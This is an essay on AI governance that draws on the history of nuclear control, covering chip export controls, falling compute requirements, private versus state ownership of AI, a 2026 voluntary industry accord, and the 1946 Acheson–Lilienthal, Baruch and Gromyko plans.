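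A copied model still needs chips to run, so compute still matters to some extent. A few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy of a large model, but serving many users takes thousands. Developers already use most of their compute to run models rather than train them, and models like o1, which reason at length before answering, need still more compute to run. A thief with few chips could therefore run only a few copies. That would limit how much a rival could strengthen its economy or army with a stolen model, but it would do much less to stop a small group that wants help with one dangerous task, such as making a pathogen.

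### The chip controls of October 2022

The United States put the idea into practice on 7 October 2022, when it banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the machinery and software that China would need to make its own. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* describes this as an experiment that previewed an international regime. The controls depended on cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, much as the wartime uranium trust had depended on Belgium for ore from the Congo. But they aimed to keep one country behind, unlike an arms control agreement, which would also bind the countries that wrote it.

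The rule applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another, so Nvidia soon designed and sold China a compliant chip, the H800, which was nearly as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. In effect it was a denatured chip, meant to be useful for ordinary work and poor for very large training runs. The American government restricted the H800 too in October 2023, after Chinese companies had already bought many of them.

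DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months, and its engineers described several ways of working around the slow connections between the chips. These figures exclude earlier experiments, so they understate the computing power the company needed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. The controls made training harder for Chinese developers without preventing it, and the ore monopoly had a similar effect on Soviet physicists.

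China also has its own version of low-grade ore, which is older chipmaking equipment that can produce advanced chips with lower efficiency and more waste. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with an advanced chip that a Chinese factory had made without extreme ultraviolet machines. Some critics of the export controls think they pushed China towards independence, while defenders reply that China was already heading there.

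Smuggling also weakens export controls on chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody keeps a register of where chips go after their first sale. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which an export ban on hardware doesn't by itself prevent.

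### How fast the requirement can shrink

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days. That compute is five times the level at which President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to report a training run. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. The developer therefore needs about 145,000 chips.

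Now suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result threefold each year. The table also shows the power the chips would draw, at the 10.2 kilowatts that Nvidia gives for a server with eight H100s:

| Years later | FLOP needed | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 185 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48,000 | 61 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 20 MW |
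| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7 MW |

After three years the run has fallen well below the old reporting level and become small enough to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a state could probably conceal a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. The paper also cites an increase in hardware performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, which over three years would cut the power needed for the same computation from 7 megawatts to less than 2.

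The example assumes that everyone has the improved algorithms, that the improvement works equally well at every scale, and that the developer wants only to match the old result. The threefold rate is plausible but uncertain. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a nearly threefold reduction each year. After three years, the developer in the example would need about 1,000 chips if the halving time were 5 months, or about 24,000 if it were 14 months.

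DeepSeek's V3 is a rough check on this rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. It estimates that DeepSeek used about a sixth as much for V3, which came out 21 months later and was at least as good. The compute needed for that level of performance therefore also fell nearly threefold a year. DeepSeek may have trained V3 partly on text written by other companies' models, in which case some of the saving came from compute those companies had already used.

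Other evidence suggests that the rate may not apply to small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments on many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023, and could explain only a small part of the estimated gain. Most of the gain came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. If future gains also depend on scale, a developer with 5,000 chips will benefit less than the table suggests. But a new design could make the requirement fall much faster.

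Nuclear physics sets a much firmer limit. In a small lump of fissile material, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they split another nucleus, so the chain reaction dies out. The smallest amount that can keep the reaction going is the critical mass, which is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235. Designers can reduce it by surrounding the material with a neutron reflector or by compressing it. Doubling the density halves the distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, which halves the critical radius. The smaller sphere has an eighth of the volume at twice the density, so the critical mass falls to a quarter.

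These methods soon reach a limit. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the American government has since said that 4 kilograms is enough for a nuclear explosive. The publicly known requirement has therefore fallen by about a third since 1945, while the compute needed in the example falls to a twenty-seventh in three years.

Producing fissile material became much cheaper. Ord reports that wartime teams abandoned centrifuges, but small Soviet and American teams got them working after the war, and they became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods of separating uranium. This parallels improvements in AI algorithms more closely than anything in bomb design does. Centrifuges made secret enrichment easier, but a state with good ones still has to obtain uranium and produce kilograms of enriched material. Nobody has found a comparable minimum amount of compute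 for a capable AI system.

### What a lead in compute still buys

Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. The developer with 145,000 chips can use the improved methods to do 27 times as much as before, and so stay ahead of a rival that has just matched its old model. A government worried about military or economic dominance may want such a lasting lead. But if the older model can help someone make a biological weapon, the leader's newer model doesn't remove that danger, though it may help people defend against it.

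*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accepts much of this. It suggests that controls on compute may mostly affect when a capability spreads, and that societies should use the delay to prepare. The delay can be short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with published weights trailed the best models by about three months on average. It had also found that a single expensive gaming chip could run models that matched the best of six to twelve months earlier. These estimates depend on benchmarks, which developers can optimize for, so the real gap may be larger. But once developers publish a model's weights, other people can use the model without the many chips needed to train it, and controlling the chips can't reverse that.

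Inspectors would probably do better to track chips from the factory than to look for data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends this because developers are learning to train a model across several distant clusters, each of which could be small. CyberScoop describes an early sign of such training from 2022, when the company Together trained a model on a mixture of chips with slow connections between them. The cost of inspection may be manageable, since a rough calculation in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) puts direct inspection of the most advanced chips at less than ten times the cost of the IAEA's verification. His scheme would combine instruments in chip factories, inspections for missing or altered chips, and a waiting period before owners could scrap old ones. It would have to start early,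 because inspectors can't easily count chips that have already disappeared.

The American government has been undecided about how strictly to limit chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. The Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, in April and allowed it again in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow such sales case by case. Chinese officials had by then begun discouraging companies from buying some American chips. Groves faced no comparable commercial pressure, because no large company stood to lose billions of dollars if he kept uranium from the Soviet Union.

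*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for keeping the chip controls even if they don't hold China back permanently. If the United States and its allies still control the supply of chips, they could later use it to support an international agreement that gives chips only to countries that accept inspection. A stock of chips also loses its value much faster than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that has made enough for a bomb has it almost permanently. A company that stops receiving new chips can keep using its old ones, but if efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, after five years the old chips will need about ten times as much electricity as new ones for the same work.

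## State monopoly and private development

The American government owned the fissile material that the Manhattan Project made, whereas companies own most of the chips that train large AI models. Zaidi and Dafoe list this first among the differences between the two technologies. It suggests that nuclear technology was easier to control because a few governments had a monopoly on it, but "monopoly" can refer to several different conditions, and only some of them would have made control easier.

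### Four meanings of monopoly

A technology is under a state monopoly when only governments fund it, own it or may lawfully possess it. A government owns a technology if it has title to the technology or its essential materials, even when a company operates the machines. It is the sole lawful user if private people may not make, hold or use the technology without its permission. The "American monopoly" of 1945 to 1949 refers instead to the period when the United States was the only country with the bomb, and a country can have that kind of monopoly even if private companies own the technology.

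These conditions began and ended at different times in the United States:

| Period | Sole funder | Legal owner | First possessor | Sole lawful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1941 | No | No | Nobody had a bomb | No |
| 1942–July 1945 | Almost | By contract | Nobody had a bomb | No specific law |
| July 1945–July 1946 | Almost | By contract | United States | No specific law |
| August 1946–August 1949 | Almost | By law | United States | Weapons and nearly all reactors |
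| September 1949–August 1954 | Almost | By law | Ended | Weapons and nearly all reactors |
| August 1954–August 1964 | No | Fuel and weapons | Ended | Weapons |
| Since August 1964 | No | Weapons | Ended | Weapons |

All four were true at the same time for only about three years. In 1939 Szilard had to borrow $2,000 from a friend to rent radium for his neutron experiments. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, American companies could own both reactors and the fuel in them. Zaidi and Dafoe's contrast with AI is therefore accurate for the 1940s, the period they studied, but the treaty that still governs the spread of nuclear weapons dates from a period when there was a private nuclear industry.

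### The cost of the bomb and the companies that built it

Ord estimates that the bomb programme's spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of American GDP and totalled about 0.75% of one year's GDP. (He also gives a peak of a two-thousandth of GDP, which doesn't fit his own budget figures.) The United States spent as much as the programme's total cost on the war every nine days, and three times as much on tanks. About two-thirds of the programme's money went on building the plants.

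At its peak, the Manhattan Project had 125,000 contractor employees, about one in every 500 working Americans, plus several thousand military personnel. Conditions were bad and many people quit, so around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. Their work totaled about 220,000 person-years.

Private companies did most of the work. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had called it a merchant of death after World War I, and it didn't want to profit from the bomb. At Oak Ridge, a subsidiary of the camera company Kodak ran the electromagnetic separation plant and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. The government paid for the plants, owned them and took everything they produced, since no company would have spent $1.8 billion on a product with one possible customer.

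AI companies have many customers, so they can pay for development themselves. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $400 billion in 2025 and spent about $90 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece that relies on press reports, says Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. That is about 17 times the inflation-adjusted cost Ord gives for the bomb, though spread over a longer period.

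A government could still afford to compete. If the United States spent 0.4% of its present GDP of roughly $30 trillion on AI, or about $120 billion a year, it would be one of the largest AI developers but would not put the others out of business. An AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would therefore not create a state monopoly unless the law also restricted companies.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

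The US Congress restricted private nuclear development in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country and of every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. A private laboratory that lawfully produced fissile material received compensation and might be allowed to keep the material, but could not own it. The Commission could distribute material for research and medicine, as long as no recipient got enough for a weapon.

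The Act was less strict about uranium ore. Companies could still mine it, as Baruch would also have allowed, but needed a licence to sell or transfer it after extraction. Congress prohibited anyone from making or acquiring an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorisation, and cancelled patents on weapons and on the production of fissile material.

Companies could apply for licences to use atomic energy for peaceful purposes, but the Commission could not license an activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. An ordinary uranium reactor always makes some plutonium, so this clause in effect ruled out private nuclear power.

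Congress removed that obstacle in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which allowed companies to build and own reactors under licence. The act hardly changed the rules on making and holding weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The government still owned the fuel until Congress gave up this ownership in 1964, according to legislative notes reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile. The same notes show that the 1964 law stated that private ownership would not reduce the government's powers to regulate nuclear material.

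Companies were slow to take up the opportunity because they feared the cost of a reactor accident. In 1957 Congress limited their liability to $560 million, most of which the government guaranteed. The nuclear industry was private from then on, but it depended on the state in a way that AI companies so far do not.

### The argument from private development

Some argue that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology because companies own it. On this view, only a few governments had nuclear technology, and each could keep its promises because it owned the plants. A government that signed an AI treaty would be making promises about technology it doesn't control.

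Having few governments involved did not guarantee agreement, since the 1946 talks failed even though only one country had the bomb. The American legal monopoly also gave Britain a reason to build its own weapon. Congress banned the exchange of information on the industrial use of atomic energy with other nations until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The ban applied even to Britain, a partner in the Manhattan Project, and British ministers decided in January 1947 to make a bomb.

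The second step, that a government can bind what it owns, has more support. The Commission's production contracts had to let its employees inspect the work frequently, and contractors could not subcontract without permission. Contractors' employees could not see secret data until the FBI had investigated them. Congress also provided that any later treaty or international agreement it approved would override conflicting parts of the Act. American officials could therefore have carried out an international plan without first rewriting the law or persuading private owners.

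Even so, the government did not always control its contractors in practice. In 1965 the Commission's inspectors found that a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, which processed government-owned uranium, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched material. That is enough for at least three bombs by the IAEA's usual estimate. Investigators never established whether someone had diverted it to Israel, as some suspected, or whether the plant had lost it in its pipes and waste.

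Contractors' employees were another weak point. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

Owning its nuclear weapons plants did not make the US government a strict regulator of them. Rockwell ran the government's Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made parts for nuclear bombs. The FBI raided the plant in 1989, and Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes committed there.

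The third step assumes that governments can't control private firms as they controlled the nuclear plants. Civil nuclear power is a counterexample. Private companies have run reactors in the United States, Japan and West Germany under national licences and, in the latter two countries, under international inspection. The three governments made promises about plants they did not own and kept those promises through domestic law. But the companies depended on a material that the state already licensed, and they had few ways to expand without the state's help.

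### How states have controlled firms

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) studied how the American state had dealt with firms and researchers in what she called strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and importance to national security. Atomic energy in 1945 hardly fits this description, because its economic value was unclear. Her cases were aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Private firms became important in all three, so these cases are probably closer to AI than the early nuclear industry is.

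Leung divided the history of each technology into three phases: it emerges and attracts support, firms commercialise it and it spreads, and finally the industry consolidates and the state and firms fight over it. The state and firms cooperate because the state wants the firms' technology and both want a strong research base. They come into conflict as the technology matures, because the state tries to keep knowledge, products and skilled people from its adversaries while the firms want to sell worldwide. She placed the start of AI's commercial phase in 2013.

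Based on this pattern, she expected the state to restrict AI firms, especially through export controls, and rejected the view that they were too powerful to regulate. She also thought firms would split into those that refused military work on ethical grounds and those that were happy to do it. She expected AI researchers, who had pushed Google into dropping a Pentagon contract in 2018, to lose influence.

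Her prediction about export controls came true within about three years, when the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. Her expectation of a split over military work has been less accurate. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These firms may still disagree about the terms of military use, but none refused the work altogether.

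Her claim that the law would increasingly constrain AI firms has mixed support. President Biden's short-lived reporting rule for large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. But no American law requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases an advanced model.

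These later events are a better test of Leung's model than the three histories, because she used the histories to strengthen the model as well as to check it. All three histories are American, so they provide little evidence about China, where the state has other means of directing companies. State control can also recede, as it did with cryptography. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies sold weakened versions abroad. The government relaxed most of these rules in 2000 after years of pressure from industry.

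Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021) offers a way to decide when the state should intervene. They call an asset strategic if it is important and affects national rivalry in ways that firms or military organisations would not take into account on their own. For example, a chip company considers the revenue from a foreign sale but not the help it gives a rival army. The bomb needed public money because no company had a commercial reason to build it. Companies already have a commercial reason to build AI, so on this reasoning the state has more cause to take specific measures, such as restricting chip exports and preventing the theft of model weights, than to fund the whole industry.

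### Nationalising AI companies

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always on similar grounds. But Congress heeded such a call in 1946, and nobody now proposes to let companies own nuclear weapons. The greater difficulty for Ackerman is that Congress could later open nuclear power stations to business while keeping weapons under state control, whereas the same AI model may help one user write software and another attack a computer network.

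Nationalising AI companies would be legally difficult without support in Congress. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the companies' owners.

Compensation was a minor issue in 1946 because the government had already paid for nearly everything it took over. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Common Dreams cites a valuation near $2 trillion for Anthropic's planned share offering. At those prices, buying both companies would cost about two-thirds of what the federal government collects in a year.

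Partial ownership would be cheaper. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported in June that both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were open to it. Trump spoke of making the public a partner in the AI revolution. CoinGape says that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which would be modeled on the 2025 deal in which the government bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Since that deal came with no board seat, a similar stake in OpenAI would give the public some of the profits but little say over safety.

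Proposals for a government AI project would not create a state monopoly either. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AI as capable as people, funded through government contracts with leading companies. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing it to the Manhattan Project in his order. The mission uses the Energy Department's laboratories and private partners to apply AI to science. Under both plans, companies would keep building their own models, and public money might help them do so faster.

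### Six companies and a voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

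According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

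The nuclear contractors of 1946 had much stricter obligations. Government employees inspected their work, and people who leaked restricted data could go to prison. Under the accord, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Publicly traded companies also choose their accountants, but a federal board has overseen those accountants since 2002, and no equivalent board oversees AI auditors.

The promises may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. According to Baker Botts, the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive conduct and is likely to demand testimony and documents. Nobody has yet tested whether it could enforce the accord this way.

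Six companies, like the handful of nuclear states, are few enough to gather in one room, and they are in one respect easier to bind because they have a government above them. But a company's signature covers only itself, whereas a state's signature on a treaty can lead to laws that cover everyone on its territory. New AI companies have also appeared much faster than new nuclear powers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and DeepSeek was founded in 2023.

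Companies also lack a state's freedom to agree on limits. Competitors that jointly slowed product development, as Amodei has proposed, might break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to restrict competition. The Defense Production Act lets the government protect some voluntary agreements from antitrust claims, but only those it helps arrange. Baker Botts notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against companies citing safety to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Congress had a similar worry in 1946, when it told the Atomic Energy Commission to refuse or restrict licences that would help create a monopoly.

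Since June 2026 the government has had a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release, and smaller developers already complain of being left out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported their objections after the White House met the largest companies in August. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework so that Congress could use it to write a law. Secrecy about the bomb did similar damage in 1945, when politicians had to rely on Groves's forecasts.

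The accord may be a first step towards such a law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for future regulation and that Democrats, who take control of Congress in 2027, want to set limits on AI. Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back. Sanders plans to reintroduce a much tougher bill in January. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the bill would create a federal AI department, suspend work on advanced AI until safety rules exist, and permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions.

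Congress passed the 1946 Act within a year of Hiroshima, before a private nuclear industry existed to oppose it. AI companies have shareholders, customers and long-term contracts, and according to the opinion piece in Common Dreams, Anthropic can't cancel about 80% of its computing commitments. The longer legislators wait, the more such commitments a strict law would disrupt.

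## International control: what the 1946 plans proposed

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 settled who would control atomic energy inside the United States. Two months earlier, the American delegate to the United Nations had offered to hand the most dangerous parts of it to an international body. American scientists and officials had worked towards that offer for two years, and in that time they had changed their minds about what kind of control could work.

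### Four kinds of control

Under inspection, states keep their mines and plants, and outsiders visit to check what happens there. Under licensing, a state or company needs permission from an international body to build or run a plant and must accept that body's conditions. Under international ownership, the body itself owns the mines and plants and employs the people who run them. Under prohibition, states promise not to make, keep or use something, whether or not anybody checks.

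A plan can combine inspection, licensing, international ownership and a ban on bombs, but they differ in what counts as proof of cheating. For a reactor that makes both electricity and plutonium, an inspector has to show that some of the plutonium went into a bomb, while a licensing body only has to show that the owner had no licence or broke its terms. If an international body owns all such reactors, any reactor it doesn't run is a violation. If there is only a ban on bombs, with no inspectors, other states have to find the bomb themselves.

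### From Bohr to Bush

In a July 1944 memorandum for President Roosevelt, Niels Bohr warned of an arms race after the war. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he asked for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". He didn't say who would check on whom, or what would happen to the plants, raw materials and bombs. Soviet spies had reported on the British research in 1941, so Stalin would have learned little from being told that a project existed.

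In September Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson to share scientific information with every country and keep only manufacturing and military details secret. They proposed that an international organisation carry out inspections. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they wanted agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks.

Bush sent Secretary of State James Byrnes a more detailed plan in November 1945, the first to proceed in stages. A UN agency would begin by spreading scientific information, and scientists would get free access to basic research everywhere. The UN would then build up an inspection system. Meanwhile, countries would gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical knowledge. Countries would agree to use all this for commercial purposes only. Finally, the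 United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

State Department officials under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky turned this into the plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December. Their one crucial change was to let a new stage begin before the previous one had finished.

### Why inspection alone would not do

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The five consultants who wrote it began by considering inspection, and unanimously concluded that a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspection and similar police methods offered no prospect of security.

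The consultants' main technical reason was that peaceful and military work involve mostly the same steps. If states may mine uranium and run reactors for electricity, an inspector can't tell from the plant what its owner intends. No single checkpoint is reliable enough, so inspectors have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. The consultants cited an estimate that one gaseous diffusion plant under national management would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as meters and accounts.

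Inspectors would also fall behind the people they were watching. A cheating state would hide any new method it discovered, and the consultants pointed out that inspectors can't search sensibly for a kind of factory they don't know is possible. Able scientists would have little reason to take the job, which would consist mainly of auditing and looking for bad faith. The consultants thought it might attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition enforcement squads.

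They also expected inspectors to cause friction in host countries. Foreigners with special privileges would question scientists, managers and probably students, and would see industrial secrets, which Americans would resent as much as anyone. Each question would imply that the host government might be lying. Sooner or later somebody would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it.

The consultants gave great weight to rivalry between states. If countries compete for uranium and build their own plants, each will suspect the others of cheating, and so have a strong reason to cheat first. This argument is less convincing than the technical one, because inspectors who could reliably catch cheats would remove much of the suspicion. But it explains why the consultants wanted to change who owned the plants rather than simply hire more inspectors.

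### Ownership as an alarm

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body under the United Nations that would own and run all dangerous atomic activities: mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium; enriching uranium; making plutonium; and researching atomic explosives. States and companies could do everything else, with licences where necessary. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and build power stations that ran on denatured fuel from the Authority. Making that fuel would generate about as much electricity as those stations did, so the Authority would own about half of any large atomic power industry.

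Ownership was meant to make cheating easy to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they said the uranium was for. The consultants called this a "red light". They admitted that a state might hide a mine or plant, but thought a whole secret programme, from ore to bombs, would be too large to conceal. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let the Authority's staff in.

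The Authority's own engineers and scientists would do much of the inspecting while they did other work. For example, an engineer helping the operators of a power station would see more than a visiting policeman and be more welcome. The consultants also wanted the Authority to do its own research, including research on explosives, so that it would recognise new dangers before anyone else. They expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as knowledge grew.

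### If the scheme collapsed

The consultants admitted that a government could seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and that UN guards could be "little more than a token" against a large state. The Authority's charter would therefore require plants and stocks of material to be spread among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize those on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it sensibly could.

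How much warning this would give depended on what the government seized. The consultants thought that a state that diverted the fuel from one safe power station might need two or three years to make a few weapons. In his June speech to the UN commission, Baruch put the time at 12 months for a state that seized a production plant, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. By comparison, Dean Acheson's committee, which included General Groves, doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build atomic weapons from scratch in five years.

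Spreading the plants among countries distributed the danger more equally but did not reduce it. Without a plan, the United States would have been the only country with the bomb for some years, whereas if the Authority had built its plants and then collapsed, several countries would have been about a year from having one. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway, and they preferred a rival that seized a plant openly to one that worked in secret.

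### Baruch's and Gromyko's versions

Baruch kept the Authority but weakened its ownership powers. He proposed "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and put uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", a vaguer word than ownership. He also wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing business arrangements. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that protecting private industry may have been one of his motives.

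The consultants' plan already included inspection and a right of access for surveys, although *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) says that Baruch added mandatory inspection. Baruch did add punishment for five offences: illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence. The nations would fix penalties in advance, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members could otherwise block such a penalty.

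The Soviet plan centred on prohibition. Under the three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), states would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information, and another would make sure states complied.

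| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Authority owns or leases the deposits and does the mining | Authority has "dominion"; private mining can continue | States keep them |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them, and owns what they produce | States keep them |
| Inspection | Authority's own staff | Authority's own staff | A UN committee, with no detailed powers |
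| American bombs | Given up at some later stage, with no date | Given up once the control system works and penalties exist | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | A warning to other states, which decide what to do | Penalties fixed in advance | "Crime against humanity", under each state's own law |
| Veto | No provision | None for violators | Stays |

The Soviet position later moved a little on inspection. The proposals of June 1947 (in English at the Marxists Internet Archive) would have let inspectors weigh, measure and analyse atomic materials and demand explanations from governments. Inspectors could only recommend action against a violator to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The plants would have stayed in national hands, under the same police methods that the American consultants had rejected a year earlier.

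Most members of the UN commission agreed with the Americans that a ban was not enough. A telegram of 19 December 1946, published by the Wilson Center (1946), quotes draft findings that a treaty outlawing atomic weapons was an essential part of control but could not protect law-abiding states by itself.

### The problem of stages

Neither side could surrender everything at once, so any agreement had to say who would go first. The American plans never fixed a timetable, but they implied an order roughly like this:

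1. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of the deposits. The United States shares most of its scientific knowledge.
2. The United States shares its industrial know-how. The Authority takes over the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and builds others abroad.
3. The United States gives up its bombs, and the Authority learns how to build them.

Suppose that one side quits after each step:

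| Quit after | The Soviet Union has given up | The United States has given up | What each is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The secrecy of its uranium deposits and control of its mines | Scientific theory | The US has its bombs, its plants and a map of Soviet uranium. The Soviet Union may have saved up to a year or so. |
| Step 2 | Also its right to build plants of its own | Also industrial know-how and legal control of its plants | The US has its bombs and can take back its plants. The Soviet Union can seize the Authority's plants on its soil and make a bomb in about a year. |
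| Step 3 | Nothing more | Also its bombs | Each can seize the plants on its own soil, but the Americans have made bombs before. |

Almost all the risk in step 1 would have fallen on the Soviet Union, which would have had to show foreigners where its uranium was while the only country with atomic bombs kept them. The United States would have lost little by stopping there. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" and trace it to Baruch's demand for an early survey of Soviet resources. But Baruch inherited much of it from the consultants, who had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job and had assured American readers that a breakdown during the transition would leave their country "in a favorable position".

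A Soviet official could also have reasoned backwards from the last step. After step 2, the United States would know far more about Soviet uranium and still have its bombs, so it might decide it was safe enough and stop there. If he expected that, he had no reason to agree to step 1. An American official could have made a similar calculation about step 2, in which the Authority would build plants on Soviet soil that Stalin could seize.

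Gromyko's sequence put the early risk on the United States instead. If the Soviet Union had quit the agreement after the bombs were gone, the Americans would still have had Oak Ridge, Hanford and the people who knew how to use them. They had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947, so they could have rebuilt the stock. Their main loss would have been information, because the Soviet Union would have shown them nothing and they wouldn't have known whether they needed to rebuild.

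Smaller steps would have helped with some of this. Two countries can exchange access to one mine for access to one laboratory, and either can stop if the other cheats. A plant can change hands again, and a destroyed bomb can be replaced if the factory still exists. But a country can't take back knowledge it has disclosed, including what a survey reveals. It would therefore make sense to leave such disclosures until late, yet the Soviet Union would have had to reveal the location of its uranium at the start.

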